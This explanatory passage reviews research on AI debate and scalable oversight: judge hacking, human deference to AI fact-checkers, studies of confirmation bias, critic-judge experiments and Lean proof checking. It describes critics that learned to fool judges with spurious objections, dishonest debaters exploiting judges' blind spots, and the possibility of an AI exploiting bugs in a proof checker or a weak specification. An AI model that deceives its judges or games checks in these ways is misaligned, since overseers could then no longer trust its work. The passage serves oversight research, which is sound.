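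Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another team, in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Debate can therefore train a model to solve problems better while making the judge's verdicts less trustworthy. That may be acceptable if developers want only the solutions, but not if they need the verdicts to decide which solutions to trust.

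### Whether the opponent can expose the trick

Supporters of debate can reply that a trick, such as the wrong sum in the picture problem, only works until the other debater points it out. The detective debates don't test this reply, because the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they added a trick, so the opponent couldn't object to the new jargon or the false choice. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test the researchers' suggestion that presentation can sway judges even when the other side can respond.

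The judges did seem to resist tricks that they noticed. The 30 per cent who correctly identified the side that had used one chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. An opponent who pointed out the trick might therefore have helped. However, the researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, and people who had rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

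Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who didn't. This is also only a correlation, but it suggests that the opponent's job includes drawing the judge's attention back to the evidence.

An opponent can expose a trick only if they can see it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If both debaters are wrong, there may be nobody to raise the right objection. Elasky and Nakasako found that AI judges in this situation tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and that reading the debate made this worse.

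A debater who knows the truth may also fail to convince the judge of it. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved only slowly. When they instead trained him to judge the solutions himself, he learned to do so accurately, so he could recognise a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

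A dishonest debater can also mislead judges by accusing an honest opponent of manipulation, and has a strong reason to do so if judges learn to distrust whoever is accused. Judges can easily check an accusation that a quotation was invented, because software can compare the quotation with the original. It is much harder to judge whether an argument is needlessly technical, because some subjects need technical language.

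There is some evidence that debate training helps overall. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories, and this made an AI judge more accurate. The reply is most convincing when a trick depends on a false statement that the judge can check. It is weaker when the judge already holds a false belief, or when the trick relies on emphasis rather than a false statement.

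### Judges with different blind spots

A jury could protect against judge hacking even when the opposing debater fails to. Suppose each of five jurors would miss the false step in 2 per cent of a liar's possible arguments, and their mistakes are independent. A majority would then miss it in fewer than one in 10,000 arguments, and a liar who tried 50 arguments would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of finding one that worked. If all five jurors make the same mistakes, the chance is 64 per cent, the same as with one juror.

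Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, makes this case for juries in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) but warns that a jury can amplify errors its members share.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, argues that juries should be assessed on the worst claims a debater can reach, not on average ones. Carro and colleagues found that voting improved accuracy in their 2026 debates with human judges. They say that by that standard their results are limited, because their debaters defended assigned statements and couldn't search for claims that would fool the jury.

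### An experiment with trained debaters and human judges

An easy first step would be to repeat the detective debates and let the opponent answer the argument that contains the trick. Some judges would read the original reply and others the new one. If the new reply removed the whole 8.6-point shift, about 1,000 judges would be enough to detect this. If the shift remained, exposing these tricks would be a weak defence.

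The decisive experiment would train the debaters and score both the main verdict and the last disputed claim in every debate. A model that imitates a panel of human judges would supply most of the verdicts for training, and the panel would regularly correct it. The researchers would save copies of the debaters at the start, middle and end of training. New judges would then settle debates from each stage.

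The researchers should also train a single adviser in the same way, but without an opponent, to measure how much the opponent helps. To detect a fall from 90 to 85 per cent in judges' accuracy on the final claims, they would need about 700 of those claims from each stage of training.

| Result as training continues | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Judges remain accurate with debaters but not with a single adviser | The opponent exposes the tricks |
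| Judges get more of the final claims wrong | The debaters have found the judges' blind spots |
| Judges settle the final claims correctly but reach more wrong verdicts | The liar is steering disputes away from the real error |
| The imitation accepts false claims that people reject | The debaters have learned to fool the imitation, not people |

The judges should include some members of the original panel and some people whose answers weren't used in training. If only the original panel became less accurate, developers could bring in new judges regularly. If both groups made the same mistakes, the debaters would have found errors that many people make.

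## Whether help makes the judge more reliable

An AI assistant can raise a judge's accuracy either by helping the judge to reason or by supplying an answer for the judge to copy. The results look the same when the assistant is usually right. But when it is wrong, a judge who defers to it will do worse than without help, while a judge who reasons should not. If judges mostly defer, one AI system is in effect approving the work of another. In the largest experiment on this question, people did best when the assistant showed them evidence without giving a verdict.

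### Giving people the claims an AI system is unsure about

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, three trained fact-checkers had voted on whether it was accurate, and the majority verdict counted as the right answer. The 475 people in the first experiment could search the web, but had no AI assistance and no special skill in fact-checking. Their scores of 75.1 per cent as individuals and 80.6 per cent by majority set the standard that AI help had to beat. (An appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the majority, which would make the raters' errors look less clustered.)

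The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotes, explains what they show about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 valid runs produced the verdict "accurate", its confidence was 61 per cent.

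The AI fact-checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower on 280 sentences. It judged 60.5 per cent of these correctly, while the majority vote of unaided raters was correct on 71.3 per cent. The researchers therefore let people decide these sentences and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest.

| Who decided | Right on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker alone | 87.7% |
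| AI fact-checker, with unaided people deciding the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI fact-checker, with people who saw its evidence deciding the 280 | 91.3% |

These figures measure accuracy on single sentences, outside any debate. The combined system did better than either people or the AI fact-checker alone, and the whole improvement came from the 280 sentences that people judged. The AI fact-checker made about 125 mistakes on the other 1,638, which people never checked because it was confident about them. That may be acceptable with an honest fact-checker whose confidence tracks its accuracy, as this one's did fairly well. But a system trained to win debates might be most confident about the claims that would most help it win.

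### Evidence without a verdict

In a second round, the researchers tested nine kinds of help on separate groups of raters, averaging about 70 people each, while a tenth group had no help. Some groups saw only the search results, or the results and the selected quotes. Others also saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning, its verdict, its confidence or some combination of these. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 difficult sentences.

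| What raters saw | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent follows from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were following the AI fact-checker, since they gained about 15 points where it was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotes gained 8 points where it was right and lost nothing where it was wrong.

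The quotes may have helped even when the AI fact-checker's verdict was wrong, because it might have found the right passage and then misread it. A rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly, but a rater who also sees the explanation is given the misreading too.

Accepting an explanation also takes raters less effort than deciding what several quotes show, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people often rely too much on AI systems for this reason. The verdict alone didn't clearly mislead people, but the verdict with a confidence score did. This is surprising because the scores for these sentences were all low and the instructions warned raters that the AI fact-checker could be wrong. Perhaps people took "65 per cent" as a reason to accept the verdict instead of checking it, but the experiment doesn't establish why some displays misled them.

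The researchers offered new groups double pay if they were right at least 80 per cent of the time, but people who saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still accepted its mistakes.

Average accuracy can hide this deference. If the rates in the table stayed the same, judges would be more accurate overall with the full explanation than with the quotes alone whenever the AI fact-checker was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. A developer who tested both displays with a good fact-checker might well choose the explanation. Judges would then be more likely to be misled when the fact-checker was wrong or dishonest.

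One group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict, much like a single-round debate. These raters were right 64.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the unaided group, though the difference could be due to chance. They didn't over-rely on either argument, but they may have ignored both. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

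The advantage of showing quotes is also less certain than it looks in the table. In a single comparison, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But with nine kinds of help, the chance that at least one would do that well by luck is closer to one in five.

### Why the benefit faded with practice

By the third round, the same pool of raters had become better at the task. Unaided individuals judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent. On the 280 difficult sentences they were right 74.1 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the less practised raters who had seen the quotes. Showing quotes to the practised raters made no clear difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 per cent.

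The most likely explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the quotes gave them little new information. The AI fact-checker hadn't improved in the meantime. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5 per cent of the time, so following them reduced the raters' accuracy more as the raters improved.

Practice may also account for much of the gain behind the headline figure of 91.3 per cent, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. To get enough ratings for a majority vote, they repeated the experiment with quotes and let people from earlier rounds take part. They compared the result with unaided ratings from the first round, when nobody had practised. In the third round, where both groups had practised, the combined system scored 90.3 per cent without quotes and 90.5 per cent with them.

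For debate, this suggests training judges before building them an assistant. It also means that an assistant's effect on new judges may not predict its effect on experienced ones.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Jain and colleagues' raters checked one sentence at a time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues asked people to evaluate an AI system's answers to whole questions, and found less benefit from help. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, each with two possible answers. They chose the questions so that the AI system was right about three-quarters of them, and told participants only that it was right most of the time.

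In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to an OpenAI chatbot. They were not allowed to look anything up elsewhere. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the chatbot's direct answers.

Each of the 192 people had exactly one question on which the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them (38 per cent) answered that question correctly. Judging from the overall figures, people were right about 82 per cent of the time when the chatbot was right. Not all of the 72 successes were due to good judgement, because in 20 of them the chatbot had switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail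 against a system that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's argument for each answer. This didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the chatbot's answer than the others and did better on the questions it got wrong. That gives some support to debate, since seeing the case for the other side seems to have made people less deferential. But the comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

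The second study gave people more time and the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes doing research. Half also received a list of subquestions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. For instance, those with the list were told to check a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" by looking up two verbs, which meant "cry" and "scream" according to GPT-4.

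This is close to amplification, with the AI system splitting the question and a person settling the small claims. The list of subquestions didn't help, as people with it were right 73 per cent of the time and people without it 74 per cent. Copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75 per cent. The quality of the list may be one reason, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the subquestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. The researchers didn't score people's answers to the subquestions, so nobody knows whether people went wrong in answering the subquestions or in combining the answers.

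On average, people's confidence in GPT-4's answer also grew during their research, even when the answer was wrong. It grew less for wrong answers, so the research had some value. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for every right answer didn't prevent confidence in wrong answers from growing.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they confirmed any of GPT-4's claims. But a wrong answer can contain nine true statements and one false one. Someone who checks five of the ten at random has an even chance of missing the false one and finding that all five are true. People who looked mainly for support would be showing confirmation bias, but even a fair-minded checker could be misled by counting confirmed claims instead of asking which ones the answer depends on. Some of the misleading support could also have come from the web pages themselves.

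Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 12 points, compared with 4 among people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if the AI answer pulled good and bad judges alike towards its own score. A jury's errors would then be correlated, because every member would have read the same mistake.

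### Knowing when not to ask

The first study, in which people talked to a chatbot, was partly a response to a more hopeful result from 2022. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people or the model did alone, and suggested that participants had learned to question the model skilfully.

But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that people who answered the factual questions correctly had sent fewer messages, an average of 4.5, than people who answered wrongly, who had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment the gap was wider, at 3.6 and 5.8. If skilful questioning had produced the improvement, longer conversations should have led to better answers. Instead, people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

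That strategy can score higher than the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, knows which 40 they are, and leaves the other 60 to a model. If the model is right about 70 per cent of any set of questions, it will get 42 of those 60. Together they score 82, which is 12 points more than the model alone. With a newer model that is right 95 per cent of the time, they score 97, and the person adds only two points. This kind of help stops mattering as models learn what people know, which is also when oversight becomes harder.

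The message counts don't prove this explanation, because people probably sent more messages about harder questions, which they would have got wrong more often anyway. In the reading-comprehension half of the experiment, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, so people may have contributed something more there.

### When a critic is worth listening to

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a way to predict when criticism will help. All its judges were AI models, and they assessed whole answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote a solution and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree with the solution or attack it.

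The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The F1 score for "correct" combines how many of the solutions the judge called correct really were, and how many of the correct solutions it recognised. The score for "incorrect" works the same way, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns below show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a right verdict.

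| Stronger model and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own check, no critic | Judge did its own check, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
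| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It helped mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. The gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the last two pairings, the critic was about equal to the unaided judge or slightly worse, and its presence made the judge stop checking. These judges summarised the criticism instead of testing it.

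The researchers conclude that a critic helps only if it is the better classifier and the judge keeps checking. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models. The judges in those pairings did check, but their scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so they mostly rose to the critic's level and could still share its mistakes.

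Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing. This result may not carry over to people, or to training, where the prospect of a reply could discourage false accusations.

The first condition fits some of the results with people. The opposing arguments in Jain and colleagues' experiment didn't help, and on those 280 sentences the AI fact-checker was a worse judge than the raters. The specialists in *DeepFact* improved when they reviewed the verdicts of an AI system that had outperformed them on the planted claims. But the quotes seemed to help even though they came from a fact-checker that was less accurate than the raters. So an assistant with poor judgement may be useful if it only finds evidence, while an assistant that argues for a conclusion should know more than the judge.

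### Leaves that a computer can check

For some leaf claims, a computer can replace human judgement altogether. The clearest example is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs in languages like Lean, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the ones before it.

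On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

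Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a program checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. A person couldn't have done this reliably step by step. Even if each check took only one judgement, and people were right 99.9999 per cent of the time, they would make at least one mistake in 77 per cent of attempts to check the whole set.

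People also didn't need to understand the argument to know that it was right. A day after the certification, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove outright. People had to understand the conclusion and trust the checker, whereas in the kind of trust Bowman described, an answer ultimately rests on something the person fully understands.

A dishonest AI system could try to fool a proof checker, much as a debater might exploit a human judge's blind spots. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that as AI models became good at finding software bugs, people found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026. Some feared that an AI system would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked.

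Developers can guard against mistakes in proof checkers in ways they can't with human judges. Several teams have written independent checkers in different programming languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, and nobody can prove anything similar about a human judge.

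### What the statement means

The computer checks the proof only against the statement as someone wrote it in Lean. People still have to confirm that this is the statement they care about, which is a separate requirement in the communities' certification. Roughly, the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that a certain function equals zero only at some well-known points and at points on one particular line. If someone accidentally defined a function that is never zero, the formal version would be trivially true, and the computer would accept a proof of it that had nothing to do with prime numbers.

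In this case the check was unusually safe. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had shaped the statement to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it, and two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also lists the three axioms behind the result. All three are standard in Lean, which rules out the simplest way to cheat, adding the desired conclusion as an axiom.

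In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns that AI-written code needs several tests before anyone can rely on it. For about 38 of 290 results, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a complete proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the whole conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did. Formal checks are still valuable, because a proof checker would have caught the sign error that led to the withdrawal of three papers without code.

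So the person has to judge only one leaf claim, that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. This claim is far smaller than the proof, but judging it takes expertise, and no program can settle it.

### Which leaves this covers

A proof checker would settle many of the inference steps that people find difficult. It could settle the "free functor" dispute once someone had written it in formal terms. It also has no belief bias, so it would always reject the invalid argument about cigarettes that students accepted because they believed its conclusion.

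Computers can also run calculations, execute code and compare quotes with their sources. In each case, part of the claim remains for a person.

| Leaf claim | What a computer can settle | What is left for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| This step in the proof is valid. | Whether the formal conclusion follows | Whether the formal version means what the debaters meant |
| If the service takes two weeks and the flight is in five, the passport will arrive in time. | The arithmetic | Whether the two weeks include time in the post |
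| The office's web page says "two weeks". | The wording | Whether the page is up to date |
| This function returns the wrong value. | What it returns for a given input | What it should return |
| Expedited service takes two weeks. | Nothing without data that people trust | Whether the office keeps to its timetable |
| Warmth outweighs what Alaska has to offer. | Nothing | The whole claim |

Most arguments about the world include steps that nobody knows how to write formally, such as the step from a study of nurses to a conclusion about night work in general. Debaters could make such a step follow logically by adding premises, for example that nurses are typical of night workers. The checker would then confirm that the conclusion follows, and the dispute would move to the new premise. This can be useful because it exposes a hidden assumption, but a person still has to judge that assumption.

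Software is an intermediate case, because a program's behaviour is formal but its purpose usually isn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports mismatches between the written instructions and the automatic tests in a standard collection of programming tasks, discovered while running debates about code. A judge who relied on those tests could have marked a correct program wrong.

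A debater who writes the formal statement can exploit the same gap. Suppose Alice says that her program sorts any list of numbers, and offers a computer-checked proof that its output is always in increasing order. The proof is valid, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet the same requirement. Bob can point this out in one sentence, and a judge who has never programmed can see that he is right. Alice then has to prove that the output also contains the same numbers as the input. With a more complicated specification, Bob might not notice what was missing, and the judge would have no reason to doubt the proof.
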